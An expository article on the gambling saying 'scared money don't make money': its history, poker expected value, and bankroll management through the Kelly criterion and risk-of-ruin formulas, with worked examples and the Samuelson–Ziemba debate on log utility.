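# "Scared money don't make money": bankroll size, caution and risk-taking

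## What the saying means

"Scared money don't make money" is a saying from gambling, especially poker. Scared money is money staked by someone who is afraid to lose it, usually because they cannot afford to. According to the saying, such people become too cautious and pass up bets that would pay on average, so they win less than they could, or lose. Investors and football coaches also use the saying.

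The hand comes from the poker teacher Mike Caro (2020), in *Why scared poker always loses*. In a small no-limit game, where players may bet everything they have on the table, the last round of betting is under way and no more cards will come. The pot, which is all the money bet so far, holds $120. An opponent now bets $150. The player can fold, which ends the hand at no further cost, or call, which means matching the $150 and comparing cards. The opponent may be bluffing. Caro supposes that a full analysis of the situation would put the chance of winning at 40%. A winning call brings in $270, the pot plus the opponent's bet, and a losing call costs $150. On average the call therefore earns

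0.4 × $270 − 0.6 × $150 = $108 − $90 = $18.

That $18 is the call's expected value, which is the average result of a bet with each outcome weighted by its probability. Folding has an expected value of zero, because the money the player put into the pot earlier is already spent. The stake is the amount risked on the bet, here $150 (in the plural, "stakes" also means the size of game a player sits in). The edge is a positive expected value relative to the stake, here 18/150, or 12%. A player can have an edge without being the favourite, because a call that risks $150 to win $270 breaks even at a winning chance of 150/420, or just under 36%.

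A player who fears the loss folds anyway. The call loses three times in five, and Caro estimates that the loss wipes out perhaps a day's profit. Choosing a certain $0 over a gamble with an expected value of $18 is risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher expected value.

The fear is understandable, because someone who makes the right call every time can still go a long while without making a profit. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average, is about $206 for this call, more than eleven times the average profit. (Poker players use "variance", the square of the standard deviation, as a general word for luck.) Ten such calls earn $180 on average, but a run of ten loses money 38% of the time, and a run of a hundred loses money about 18% of the time.

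How much the scatter matters depends on the player's bankroll, the total fund from which buy-ins come. A buy-in is the money a player brings to the table, usually 100 big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In Caro's game it is $2, so a buy-in is $200 and the call risks three-quarters of it. Ruin is the loss of the whole bankroll. A player whose bankroll is only $150 faces a 60% chance of ruin on this one call. For a player with $6,000, the same loss takes 2.5% of the bankroll.

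Poker players do not agree on what belongs in a bankroll. Wiesenberg, in *MCU Dictionary of Poker*, allows the word to mean either all of a player's capital or only the part brought to one session. Caro (2009), in *Mike Caro poker word is Bankroll*, defines it as the money a person has set aside for poker, though he acknowledges that some players mean the wad of cash in their pocket. The *Glossary* of a University of Alberta thesis defines it as all of a gambler's available funds, as distinct from the money on the table. A player with $150 in a poker account and a good salary is near ruin on the narrowest definition but not on a broader one. The most useful sense for judging a bet is the money a person can draw on for betting, though that leaves open whether savings and future pay count.

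### Where the wording comes from

The older form of the saying is "scared money never wins". In *“Scared money never wins” (gambling, Wall Street adage)*, the etymologist Barry Popik traces it in print to 22 March 1942, when Ed Sullivan, then a New York newspaper columnist, called it "an old and true gambling adage". The following year Sullivan's column credited it to a diceman, whose remark the gambler Nick the Greek liked to repeat. In 1957 the columnist Walter Winchell placed it at "the racetracks and other gaming places".

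From there it spread to people who were not gambling in the ordinary sense. Popik's examples include a book on the United States Army, a college sports meet in 1969, and the businessman Robert Brennan, who rebuilt a burnt-down New Jersey racetrack and told *Sports Illustrated* in 1985 that he was afraid of nothing. Charles Schwab, the founder of the brokerage, passed it on to small investors as a professional gambler's advice. Business has a similar saying, "a scared nickel never made a dime". Popik, in *“A scared nickel never made a dime” (business adage)*, cites its use by Merle Robbins, the barber who invented the card game Uno, in a Cincinnati newspaper in 1980.

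The "don't make money" form is harder to date. The best account is an Associated Press story from December 2021, *Florida's Billy Napier embraces 'scared money' catchphrase*, which describes it as an old investment phrase that caught on among gamblers and reached a wider public through the rapper Young Jeezy's 2009 song "Scared Money". The song's date is well supported, since The Fader posted the track on 9 December of that year in *Young Jeezy f. Lil Wayne, “Scared Money” MP3* (2009). By 2012 an investment blog, The Reformed Broker, was crediting Jeezy with the line in *scared money dont make no money* (2012) and using it to criticize investors who had fled to safety after the financial crisis.

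The phrase is probably much older than the song, since Napier, a football coach, remembered hearing it at poker games in his youth. The Associated Press says investors used it before gamblers did, but gives no early example. Popik's evidence for the older wording suggests the opposite order, since the early uses are all from gambling and Schwab openly borrows from gamblers. A gambling origin seems more likely for both forms, though nobody has shown it for the newer one.

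The early dice examples make the saying's meaning puzzling. No bet at a casino's dice table has a positive expected value for the player, so a frightened player gives up no profit on average, and one too frightened to bet loses less than a bold one. A 1951 newspaper article in Popik's collection reports experiments by a psychologist named Thouless, who held that wanting a result too strongly leads to too much effort, and so to failure. This explanation might be true of a golfer's putt, but it doesn't apply to fair dice. As advice about bets, the saying makes sense only where the frightened person has an edge to give up. It fits poker naturally, because players win from each other and skill decides who has the edge.

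### How fear costs money at the table

Scared players lose money most visibly by folding to large bets. Caro estimates that hands like the $150 call come up about seven times in a normal session, which at $18 each would make the loss $126 a session. Seven looks high for close decisions about bets of three-quarters of a buy-in. A lower number would still support the argument, because careful players build their profit a few dollars at a time in small pots, and a handful of wrong folds in big pots can cancel many hours of that profit. Caro thinks many folds cost far more than $18, sometimes $100 or more even in small games.

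The damage grows once opponents notice the player's fear. Suppose an opponent with a worthless hand bets $150 into the same $120 pot. The bluff wins $120 if the player folds and loses $150 if the player calls, so it breaks even when the player folds about 56% of the time. On average, it loses $42 against a player who folds 40% of the time, while the same bluff earns $39 against a frightened player who folds 70% of the time. Caro's point is that betting too often and too much, normally a mistake, becomes a winning strategy against scared opponents. PokerZone's *Poker Dictionary* applies the term "scared money" to the player instead of the cash, and its example sentence is about winning by bullying such a player out of the pot.

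Fear also shrinks the bets that players make with good hands. Matthew Hilger, co-author of *The Poker Mindset*, discusses this in a column for the magazine Card Player. Players who mainly want to avoid losing are content to win a small pot, so they bet too little, or not at all, when a worse hand would have paid them. In a hypothetical example, a player on the last round holds a hand that is probably best. One time in ten the opponent has a better one and will call any bet. Worse hands will call a $40 bet 60% of the time and a $100 bet 40% of the time. Beyond the existing pot, the small bet earns an average of 0.6 × $40 − 0.1 × $40 = $20, and the large bet earns 0.4 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $30. Nobody at the table sees the $10 difference, and a player who bets small and wins the pot is unlikely to feel it as a loss.

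Small bets have another drawback earlier in a hand, when more cards are still to come. A player with a modest hand who bets little lets opponents stay in cheaply and draw a better one. Hilger writes in Card Player that this player loses less each time an opponent draws a better hand, but that this happens more often. The same fear also keeps players from entering pots with hands that would probably make a small profit.

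Not bluffing is a less obvious way to lose money. If a player bets big only with strong hands, observant opponents fold to those bets, so even the strong hands earn less. How much this costs depends on who else is playing. Hilger thinks beginners overrate bluffing and that bluffing very little is usually wiser at low stakes. The cost comes at middle and high stakes, where opponents notice the pattern.

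According to Caro, these habits make the too-cautious player's days unusually stable, with few big losses and few big wins. This stability is comfortable, which makes the problem hard for the player to notice. It is also hard for others to notice because good players fold a lot too, so a single fold is almost no evidence of fear. Caro says that winners fold more often and more wisely than their opponents, and that nobody should make reckless calls to prove a point.

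The example assumes the player knows the chance of winning is 40%. In a real game the player has to estimate it, and calling loses money on average if the chance is below about 36%. A player whose honest estimate is 35% is right to fold on that estimate. But fear can also lead a player to lower the estimate to 35%, and the player may not know whether that has happened.

### Two claims in one sentence

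Saying that scared money "never wins" overstates the case, as does the title of Caro's article. In the text, Caro concedes that a scared player may still eke out a profit in the long run, and that otherwise winning players end up losing only in the worst cases. Scared players usually earn less than they could have. Wiesenberg defines scared money, partly as a joke, as money a player is afraid to lose "(and thus probably will)", which shows how easily the saying shifts from meaning a smaller profit to meaning an outright loss.

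Exaggeration aside, the saying makes a causal claim, that a short bankroll makes people too cautious, and a normative one, that their caution is a mistake. Either could hold without the other, but people rarely separate them, perhaps because the word "too" in the causal claim already relies on the normative one.

Having little money does not by itself make anyone play worse. Caro, in Poker1's *“Mad Genius” ego damage and the nature of poker*, calls it a myth that short money is at a big disadvantage. A hundred separate attempts with $50 each offer about the same prospects overall as $5,000 gathered in advance, provided the person plays the same type of poker. Each $50 buy-in is much more likely to be lost, and a player who has just lost one may have to leave a good game, but the size of the bankroll does not affect the cards. So if scared money does worse decision by decision, it must be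 because people with little money decide differently. That claim about behaviour could be false, since a player who is short of cash might just as well gamble wildly to win it back.

The normative claim can be false even where the causal one is true. The $18 is an average, but a player who has staked the rent has to live with the result of this one hand. If losing $150 means eviction, the calculation that made calling look obviously right leaves out most of the harm. A player with a small enough bankroll is right to fold Caro's hand, and their mistake was probably joining that game.

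Caro's article describes "sensible" and "conservative" people, whose personalities lead them to look for large advantages before they will risk much. It never mentions a short bankroll, and well-funded players can have that temperament too. Hilger writes in Card Player that a player may be scared because the bankroll is thin, after a losing run or a move to a bigger game, or because of a general aversion to losing money that persists with an adequate bankroll. The fear arises partly because people respond to the dollar amount. Hilger observes that most can accept losing $80 in a $1–$2 game, while losing $1,600 at $20–$40 feels like a lot of money, although it is the same number of bets.

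The saying's causal claim is about people who cannot afford to lose, but its advice is best supported for people who can. A player with $6,000 who faces a $150 call has little excuse for giving up $18 by folding. The same advice could seriously harm a player who is betting the rent money.

Napier used the saying without reference to a bankroll. In September 2021, with his Louisiana-Lafayette team leading 14–3 and seconds left in the half, he turned down an easy field goal from the one-yard line and went for the touchdown, telling his assistants over the headset that scared money don't make money. His team barely scored. Napier told reporters that such decisions are "very calculated" and rest on work with analytics companies. This is the respectable form of the normative claim, that people should work out the odds and then act without flinching. He also joked, according to the Associated Press,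 that the phrase would help him justify all the fourth downs he goes for and fails to convert. Because the saying can excuse any failed gamble, it can't be used to distinguish good gambles from bad ones, which requires knowing the odds, the payoffs and the size of the bankroll.

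## How to choose stakes that a bankroll can bear

A bet with a positive expected value can still be too big. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bettor can bet on it repeatedly at even money. Each dollar staked on heads earns 20 cents on average, so a bettor who wants only the highest expected value stakes the whole bankroll on every flip. The chance of having any money left after ten flips is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Staking the smallest possible amount makes ruin least likely, but the bankroll hardly grows. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out a stake between these extremes.

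### The Kelly stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before they are widely known, though with some errors. The paper is about communication theory, and its main result is that at fair odds the gambler's money can grow exactly as fast as the wire transmits information. Gamblers took from it a method for deciding how much to bet.

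Take a bet that pays b dollars for each dollar staked, wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of the current bankroll multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over a long series, wins make up a share p of the bets and losses a share q, so the growth rate per bet, in logarithms, settles at

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f).

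This is highest where its slope is zero:

pb / (1 + bf) = q / (1 − f), which gives f* = p − q/b.

That f*, the Kelly stake, equals the edge divided by the odds b. At even money it equals the edge, p − q. Without an edge, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the bettor should not bet.

For the 60/40 coin, the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll, and growth is about 2.0% per flip. A 10% stake gives growth of 1.5%. A 40% stake gives slightly less than zero, even though it has the highest expected gain of the three, 8% of the bankroll per flip. Growth suffers because a 40% gain and a 40% loss, in either order, turn $100 into $84. If 100 flips bring exactly 60 heads, the 20% bettor ends with 7.5 times the starting bankroll, the 10% bettor with 4.5 times, and the 40% bettor with only 0.78 times. The high average at 40% comes from rare runs with many more than 60 heads.

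Maximising g is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the bankroll. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, trace the logarithm to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their wealth. Under this rule, called log utility, a given percentage change counts the same at any level of wealth, a halving exactly cancels a doubling, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Someone who values money this way picks the Kelly stake even for a single bet.

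Kelly used the logarithm for a different reason. It adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He wrote that a gambler whose wife allowed him a dollar a week, with no reinvestment of his winnings, should maximise expected value instead. Kelly's argument therefore applies only when winnings go back into the bankroll and the gambler makes a great many bets. Even then, the economist Paul Samuelson denied that everyone should want the fastest growth.

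The advantage of Kelly staking can take a very large number of bets to appear. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who developed card counting in blackjack, brought Kelly's method to gamblers. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) gives the example of a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 flips, the Kelly bettor still has a 16% chance of being behind, and only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who staked half as much on the same flips.

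The $150 call from Caro's hand pays 1.8 to 1 and wins 40% of the time. Its Kelly stake is 0.4 − 0.6/1.8, or 6.7% of the bankroll, so $150 is the right size for a bankroll of $2,250. But the opponent chose the $150. Poker players mostly control which game they sit in, so they need a method that starts from results over many hands.

### Risk of ruin at fixed stakes

Suppose a player picks a game and never leaves it. Let B be the bankroll, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the player's results per 100 hands, all in big blinds. The probability of ever going broke, or risk of ruin, is about

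exp(−2μB/σ²).

Bill Chen posted this formula and its derivation in *Bankroll Requirements*, a newsgroup thread started by Weideman (1997). Chen begins with a player who makes $1 even-money bets and wins each with probability p, a little over one half. Let x be the chance of ever falling $1 behind. The player can do this by losing the first bet, or by winning it and later dropping $2. A $2 drop has probability x², so x = (1 − p) + px², and the solution below 1 is x = (1 − p)/p. Losing B dollars means dropping $1 B times, which has probability xᴮ. If w is the average win per bet and is small, xᴮ is close to exp(−2wB). Rescaling from $1 bets to a game with standard deviation σ gives the formula. Weideman fitted the same coin-flip model to the average and spread of a player's results, and reached the same answer after dropping very small terms.

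The formula assumes that the stakes never change, that the player never withdraws money, and that the win rate is known, constant and small relative to the standard deviation of results. It also assumes that hands are independent and that their combined results are roughly normally distributed. Because it assumes that the player goes on forever, it somewhat overstates the risk of going broke for anyone who plans to stop.

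A player who wins 5 big blinds (bb) per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 bb per 100 hands, has a 13.5% risk of ruin with 20 buy-ins (2,000 bb). The risk falls to 5% with 30 buy-ins and 1.8% with 40. If the player really wins only 2.5 bb per 100 hands, the risk with 20 buy-ins is 37%. A player who only breaks even will eventually go broke with any bankroll.

An older method, from Mason Malmuth's book *Gambling Theory and Other Topics*, underestimates the risk of going broke. It sets the required bankroll at the most that a very unlucky player with unlimited funds would be down at any point. As Weideman pointed out, this counts players who lost more than their bankroll and later recovered as survivors, though they would have been out of the game. Chen calculated that a bankroll of σ²/μ carries a 13% risk of ruin, compared with 5% under Malmuth's method.

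### Buy-ins and Kelly fractions

That bankroll, σ²/μ, is also the Kelly bankroll. When each hand risks only a small part of the money, growth per 100 hands is approximately

μ/B − σ²/(2B²),

which is highest at B = σ²/μ. For the 5 bb player this is 10,000/5 = 2,000 bb, or 20 buy-ins. Someone with 40 buy-ins in the same game is betting half Kelly. Betting a fixed part of the Kelly stake is called fractional Kelly.

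A Kelly player differs from the player in the ruin formula by moving to smaller games after losses and bigger ones after wins. In theory this player never goes broke, since a fraction of something is never all of it. The losses can still be severe. Thorp gives the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll as x raised to the power 2/c − 1, where c is the part of the Kelly stake that the player bets. At full Kelly the chance of at some time seeing the bankroll halved is 50%, and at half Kelly it is 12.5%. (Earlier versions of Thorp's chapter had the exponent wrong by a factor of two, so older copies give different figures.)

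The table is for a game with a standard deviation of 100 bb per 100 hands. Its last three columns are for a player who wins 5 bb per 100 hands and keeps adjusting the stakes so that the bankroll stays at the same number of buy-ins.

| Buy-ins | Ruin at fixed stakes, winning 5 bb | Ruin at fixed stakes, winning 2.5 bb | Part of Kelly stake | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever being halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
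| 10 | 37% | 61% | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 37% | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% | 2/3 | 89% | 25% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 13.5% | 1/2 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 1/4 | 44% | 0.8% |

A player with 20 buy-ins and fixed stakes has a 37% chance of ever losing half the bankroll, compared with 50% for the Kelly player. The Kelly player raises the stakes after winning, which puts earlier winnings at risk again, and recovers slowly after moving down. Moving between stakes protects against ruin and speeds up growth, but it doesn't prevent large swings in the bankroll.

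Half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth for a much smaller chance of a large loss. In this game the full Kelly player typically needs about 55,000 hands to double the bankroll and the half Kelly player about 74,000. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred half Kelly or something near it.

A player can also start from the loss they could bear. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) uses the example of someone who wants at most a 10% chance of ever falling more than 30% below the starting bankroll. For that limit, Thorp's formula gives about 27% of the Kelly stake, or 75 buy-ins for the 5 bb player. Few poker players keep that many, and most would probably be surprised to need so much money.

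These shortcuts fail for bets that can lose a large part of the bankroll at once. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, consider a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it otherwise. The approximation based on mean and variance gives a stake of the whole bankroll, which shrinks the bankroll by about 1.7% per bet. The exact Kelly stake, two-thirds of the bankroll, grows it by 4% per bet. The shortcuts are quite safe for a player with 40 buy-ins who plays one table, but not for a player with three buy-ins.

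### How ruin comes back

A real player cannot keep moving down in stakes, because every casino and website has a smallest game. Someone already in that game is playing fixed stakes, so the ruin formula applies again. Thorp notes that the risk of ruin is negligible if the minimum bet is tiny compared with the starting bankroll. That is easier to manage online, where games cost a few dollars, than in a casino where the smallest buy-in is $200.

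Living expenses are worse, since they don't shrink with the stakes. Suppose the 5 bb player plays 30,000 hands a month with a $2 big blind, earns $3,000 on average and spends $1,500 on rent and food. The bankroll grows as if the player won only 2.5 bb, so at fixed stakes the risk of ruin with 20 buy-ins is 37% instead of 13.5%. If the player moves down to a $1 big blind after a bad run, average earnings fall to $1,500, which only covers the rent and food. The bankroll no longer grows on average, and a player who stays there will eventually go broke despite beating the game.

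Spending in good times has the same effect. Caro (2009), in *Mike Caro poker word is Money*, calls this the biggest mistake players make with bankrolls. In his example, a player turns $200 into $20,000, spends $15,000 and then loses the remaining $5,000. The player is broke despite being $14,800 ahead at poker.

### When the edge is smaller than it looks

All these calculations start from a win rate that the player has to estimate. If the true edge is half the estimate, a full Kelly bettor is betting double Kelly, and growth falls to about zero. For example, a bettor who believes the coin is 60/40 stakes 20% of the bankroll. If the coin is really 55/45, growth at that stake is −0.01% per flip, while a 10% stake would have grown the bankroll by 0.5% per flip. Underestimating the edge does less harm, because someone who bets half of the correct Kelly stake still gets three-quarters of the maximum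 growth.

People also tend to overestimate their edge, because they bet where their estimates look good, and some of those estimates look good only by luck. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) ranked 36,570 online poker players who had each played at least 1,000 hands in six months. The top tenth had won about 33 bb per 100 hands, counting each hand equally and ignoring the rake (the house's commission). Those still playing over the next six months won about 5 bb per 100 hands. Half of the ranked players had played fewer than about 2,250 hands, so a player with a longer record should expect a smaller fall in their win rate.

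Even a long record gives only a rough estimate of a player's win rate. For a standard deviation of 100 bb per 100 hands, the standard error of a measured win rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is 10 bb per 100 hands after 10,000 hands, 4.5 bb after 50,000 and 2.2 bb after 200,000. *Playing the Player* (2025), a paper on poker-playing software, reports swings of up to 18 bb per 100 hands within 10,000-hand stretches, and recommends playing 50,000 to 200,000 hands before trusting a result. So a player who has measured a win rate of 5 bb over 200,000 hands still can't rule out a true rate of 2.5 bb, and the table shows how much difference that makes.

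The remedy is to lower the estimate before using it. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the estimate by s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of true edges among comparable bets and τ² is the variance of the estimation error. Suppose the true win rates of comparable players average zero, with a standard deviation of 4.5 bb. A player who has measured 5 bb over 50,000 hands should then assume 2.5 bb. The true average may be below zero, since Potter van Loon and colleagues found only 32% of their players ahead after the rake.

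Betting full Kelly on half the estimate is the same as betting half Kelly on the raw estimate. A player who halves the estimate and then bets half Kelly is betting quarter Kelly on the raw figure, and *The Axiomatic Trader* points out that this corrects twice for one problem. The double correction errs on the safe side and makes sense for someone who wants smaller swings as well as protection from a wrong estimate. For the player with the measured 5 bb, it means keeping 80 buy-ins.

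In 1994 Thorp put up $50,000 of his own money to test a friend's sports-betting system, using Kelly stakes based on deliberately low estimates of the edge. After 101 days of betting, the profit was $123,000, compared with an expected $89,000 or so, and the bets had never drawn the bankroll down by more than about $10,000. One good run proves little about the method, but the low estimates would have helped protect the bankroll if the system had been weaker than it looked.

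### Deciding when to move down

A player should decide in advance when to move down. Poker stakes come in steps, so nobody can follow a Kelly fraction exactly. One workable plan is to enter each game with 40 buy-ins and drop to a game half the size when 20 are left, which make 40 in the smaller game. A player with $8,000 in a $1–$2 game would move down at $4,000 and up to $2–$4 at $16,000. If the player stays at $1–$2 instead of moving up, the chance of ever falling to $4,000 is 13.5% with a true win rate of 5 bb per 100 hands and 37% with a rate of 2.5 bb.

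The best-known rules of this kind come from Chris Ferguson, a former world champion who set out in 2006 to turn nothing into $10,000 online, starting with free tournaments. Steve Zolotow lists the limits in Card Player's *Bankroll management for the new year*: a player puts at most 5% of the bankroll into a cash game and at most 2% into a large tournament, and leaves any no-limit cash game once more than 10% of the bankroll is on the table. Zolotow would ignore the last rule when the game is good and the player is playing well. That rule is the most expensive of the three to follow because it cuts short a winning session, while the first two limit what a player can lose.

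Ferguson reached $10,000 in 18 months and later about $28,000, then began losing. When Harrison interviewed him for *NBC National Heads-Up Poker Champion Chris Ferguson*, he was down to about $9,000 and had dropped from $25–$50 games to $10–$20 and then to $5–$10. He found moving down hard, and said that many players move up after losing. His rules let him keep playing after he had lost two-thirds of his bankroll, but they were looser than they sound. With $9,000 in a $5–$10 game, he had 900 big blinds, or nine standard buy-ins, and met the 5% limit only by buying in for less than half the standard amount. A short stack swings less, so the table above exaggerates the danger, but a player who copies the 5% rule should check what it means in big blinds.

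### Caro's case for playing above a bankroll

Caro disagrees with much of this advice. In Poker1's *Poker's untold truth about money management* (2011), he argues that no formula should govern how much of their own money people risk, provided they have an edge. Bigger games raise both the chance of getting rich soon and the chance of going broke, and how to weigh the two is a personal choice. He finds Kelly hard to model for poker. He also thinks it silly to keep cutting the risk of losing $200 that a player could easily replace, though a bankroll of $200,000 is worth protecting. He says most players get this backwards by being careful with small bankrolls and bold with large ones.

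The ruin formula supports part of his case. The 5 bb player has about a 13.5% chance of losing all of twenty separate $200 buy-ins, about the same as the chance of losing a single $4,000 bankroll. A wage earner who can find another $200 every month therefore effectively has a bankroll larger than $200. But a player who can't replace their last $200 has about a 90% risk of ruin in a $1–$2 game, even with a 5 bb win rate.

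Caro's evidence from experience is weaker. He says most successful players lost many small bankrolls before their luck turned, but many unsuccessful players must have done the same without ever getting lucky. In the early 1980s he wrote a magazine column contrasting "plodders" with "adventurers". He admits that many careful readers then decided they were adventurers, and he guesses that most of them went broke. Ferguson, in Card Player's *All Inbox*, calls playing over one's bankroll a recipe for disaster, even for players who can beat the game.

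In *Mike Caro poker word is Build*, Caro tells players who can't replace a small bankroll to play conservatively and skip some borderline bets. When he tries a larger game because it looks especially profitable, he leaves at once if he loses about 20% of his bankroll. For a $2,000 bankroll that took some effort to gather, he suggests starting in a $3–$6 limit game, where the larger fixed bet is $6, and moving up to $5–$10 at $5,000 and $10–$20 at $10,000. The starting bankroll equals 333 of those $6 bets. For a player who averages a win of one such bet an hour, with a standard deviation of ten bets, the ruin formula gives about a 0.13% risk of losing the whole bankroll.

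## How to tell a sound refusal of risk from a mistake

Two players can fold to the $150 bet in Caro's hand, one of them correctly and the other by mistake, because they have different amounts of money. A player facing a bet, or someone judging the player afterwards, can go through four steps:

1. Work out the expected value. If it is negative, refuse the bet, unless a lot depends on reaching a particular sum.
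2. Decide which money counts as the bankroll.
3. Work out what the bet is worth to someone with that bankroll.
4. Allow for doubt about the edge, and for any harm that a loss would do beyond the money itself.

If the bet is still worth more than nothing at the end, refusing it is a mistake. The result of the hand is irrelevant, because this call loses three times in five even when calling is the right decision.

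### What the call is worth

The call passes the first check, with an expected value of $18. Log utility is a reasonable way to start on the third. A player with bankroll B who calls ends up with B + 270 dollars 40% of the time and B − 150 dollars 60% of the time. Under log utility, that prospect is worth as much as a sure gain of

(B + 270)^0.4 × (B − 150)^0.6 − B.

The table gives this value for several bankrolls, with the chance of winning at which calling and folding would be equally good.

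| Bankroll | Value of calling | Winning chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$20 | 45.2% |
| $1,110 | $0 | 40.0% |
| $2,250 | +$9 | 37.8% |
| $6,000 | +$15 | 36.5% |
| $10,000 | +$16 | 36.2% |

Folding is the better choice for a player with a bankroll below about $1,110. A player with $500 is $20 better off folding, while a player with $10,000 who folds gives up about $16, nearly the whole expected value.

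An easier approximation is the expected value minus the variance divided by twice the bankroll. For this call that is 18 − 42,336/(2B), or $8.60 at a bankroll of $2,250. The estimate is too low for very small bankrolls (−$24 at $500), but its sign is correct except close to the threshold.

The threshold is below $2,250, the bankroll for which $150 is the Kelly stake. A player with $1,500 would prefer a smaller bet, but the opponent has fixed the size, so the choice is between betting $150 and folding. A bet that is somewhat too big can still be better than no bet, so exceeding the Kelly stake is not enough to justify a fold.

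### Which money counts

Money outside the poker account can reverse the answer. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, works out the best stakes for someone with log utility who has betting money g and outside wealth w, which the bets can't touch. For a single even-money bet that wins with probability p, the best share of the betting money to stake is

(2p − 1)(1 + w/g),

up to a maximum of all of it. With no outside wealth, this is the ordinary Kelly stake. In dollars, it comes to (2p − 1)(g + w), so the bettor is simply applying the Kelly fraction to everything they have. Someone with $500 for betting and $2,000 elsewhere should stake the whole $500 on one flip of the 60/40 coin.

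A series of bets calls for more caution than a single bet. Viswanathan considers 25 flips of the same coin by a player whose outside wealth is 1,000 times the betting money. Under the one-bet formula, this player would stake everything at once. But the best first bet is about 66% of the betting money, because a player who loses it all can't bring in outside money and misses 24 more favourable flips. Towards the end there are fewer flips left to miss, so a player whose betting money is still tiny compared with the outside wealth should stake all of it. If the winnings grow much larger than the outside wealth, the best stake falls back towards 20%.

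Viswanathan was responding to an experiment in which many people bet more than the Kelly fraction, and some of them bet everything they had in the game. Such bets can be rational for someone with enough money outside the game. By the same reasoning, some folds that look prudent are hard to defend.

Suppose a player has $500 in a poker account, a salary, and $5,000 of savings and spare pay. The bankroll for judging the call is then $5,500, and calling is worth about $14. The call would break even with only $610 of outside wealth. Savings the player would never bet still count here because they soften the loss, though they can't keep the player in the game afterwards. Future pay counts only if it will be left over after living expenses.

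Suppose the player has $700, and $500 of it is next week's rent. If the player can't risk the rent, the bankroll is $200 and the call is worth about −$77. A player who has only the rent has no bankroll and should refuse any bet that could lose money, however good the odds.

### Doubt about the edge and costs beyond the money

Being unsure of the odds doesn't by itself change a single decision of this kind. A player who thinks the chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 50% should treat it as 40%. But it does matter if the player's estimates tend to be too high or too low. A player with $10,000 can overestimate the chance by almost four percentage points before the call becomes a mistake, while a player with $2,250 can overestimate it by only about two. Someone with a small bankroll therefore has good reason to decline close bets that a richer player should take.

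Doubt about the probabilities matters more when the Kelly formula recommends a very large stake. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai. Pabrai estimated an 80% chance of at least doubling his money within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The formula recommended staking 97.5% of his wealth, but he put in 10%. Ziemba reasonably thinks a bet far below 97.5% was appropriate, because the probabilities might be wrong and Pabrai had other opportunities.

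Losing can also cost more than the stake. Because the call loses 60% of the time, an extra cost of $30 after a loss cancels its average profit of $18, even for a player who doesn't mind risk. A $50 late fee on the rent would be enough, and so could having to leave a good game. If a player expects to win another $40 that evening and can't buy back in after losing, calling puts that $40 at risk too, at an average cost of $24.

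In *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, Whelan (2025) finds the same kind of loss over a longer period. A gambler with a 1% edge at even money, who always stakes 1% of the starting sum and stops after tripling that sum, goes broke 13% of the time. If each win pays 20 times the stake and the edge stays at 1%, the gambler goes broke 64% of the time. Average final wealth falls from 2.6 to 1.1 times the starting sum because more gamblers go broke and can no longer benefit from the edge.

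These costs should enter the calculation only once. Log utility already treats the loss of the last dollar as infinitely bad, so a player who has set the rent aside as untouchable shouldn't also add the cost of eviction. It is often more realistic to count the rent money as part of the bankroll and estimate what paying late would cost.

### Whether log utility is the right standard

The threshold of $1,110 depends on log utility, and Samuelson objected to imposing that on everyone. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, first published in 1979, he granted that over enough bets someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He saw no reason to change his tastes because of this. A strategy that finishes ahead most of the time can still do very badly the rest of the time.

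In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson made the point with three investors who can buy a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. Tom, whose utility is the square root of wealth, puts in everything. Dick has log utility and puts in half. Harriet has utility −1/w, where w is her wealth, and puts in two-ninths. To Harriet, her own choice is worth as much as a sure gain of 11%, while Dick's is worth no gain at all. If she copies Dick, she gives up that 11% every time the investment is repeated, and the harm doesn't average out however many times that happens.

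Ziemba replies that Samuelson's points are correct but do not count against using Kelly's method with care, and that nobody claimed it maximises every kind of utility. In his own simulation, each bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly bettor finishes with about $17,000, but the unluckiest has $18 left, and 13% finish no better than they started. At half Kelly, the median is about $8,000, the worst result is $145, and fewer than 5% fail to make a profit. Ziemba recommends smaller bets to people who find the full Kelly risks too great, which is roughly what Harriet would do anyway.

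The two men agree about the mathematics, and their remaining dispute affects Caro's hand only for bankrolls between $1,110 and $2,250. In that range Dick calls and Harriet folds, and an outsider has no grounds for telling either of them that they are wrong. The call breaks even for Harriet at exactly $2,250 because she values a full Kelly bet at zero. Both players fold with $500 and call with $10,000, when the call is worth $14 to her. Folding with $10,000 makes sense only for a player much more cautious than Harriet.

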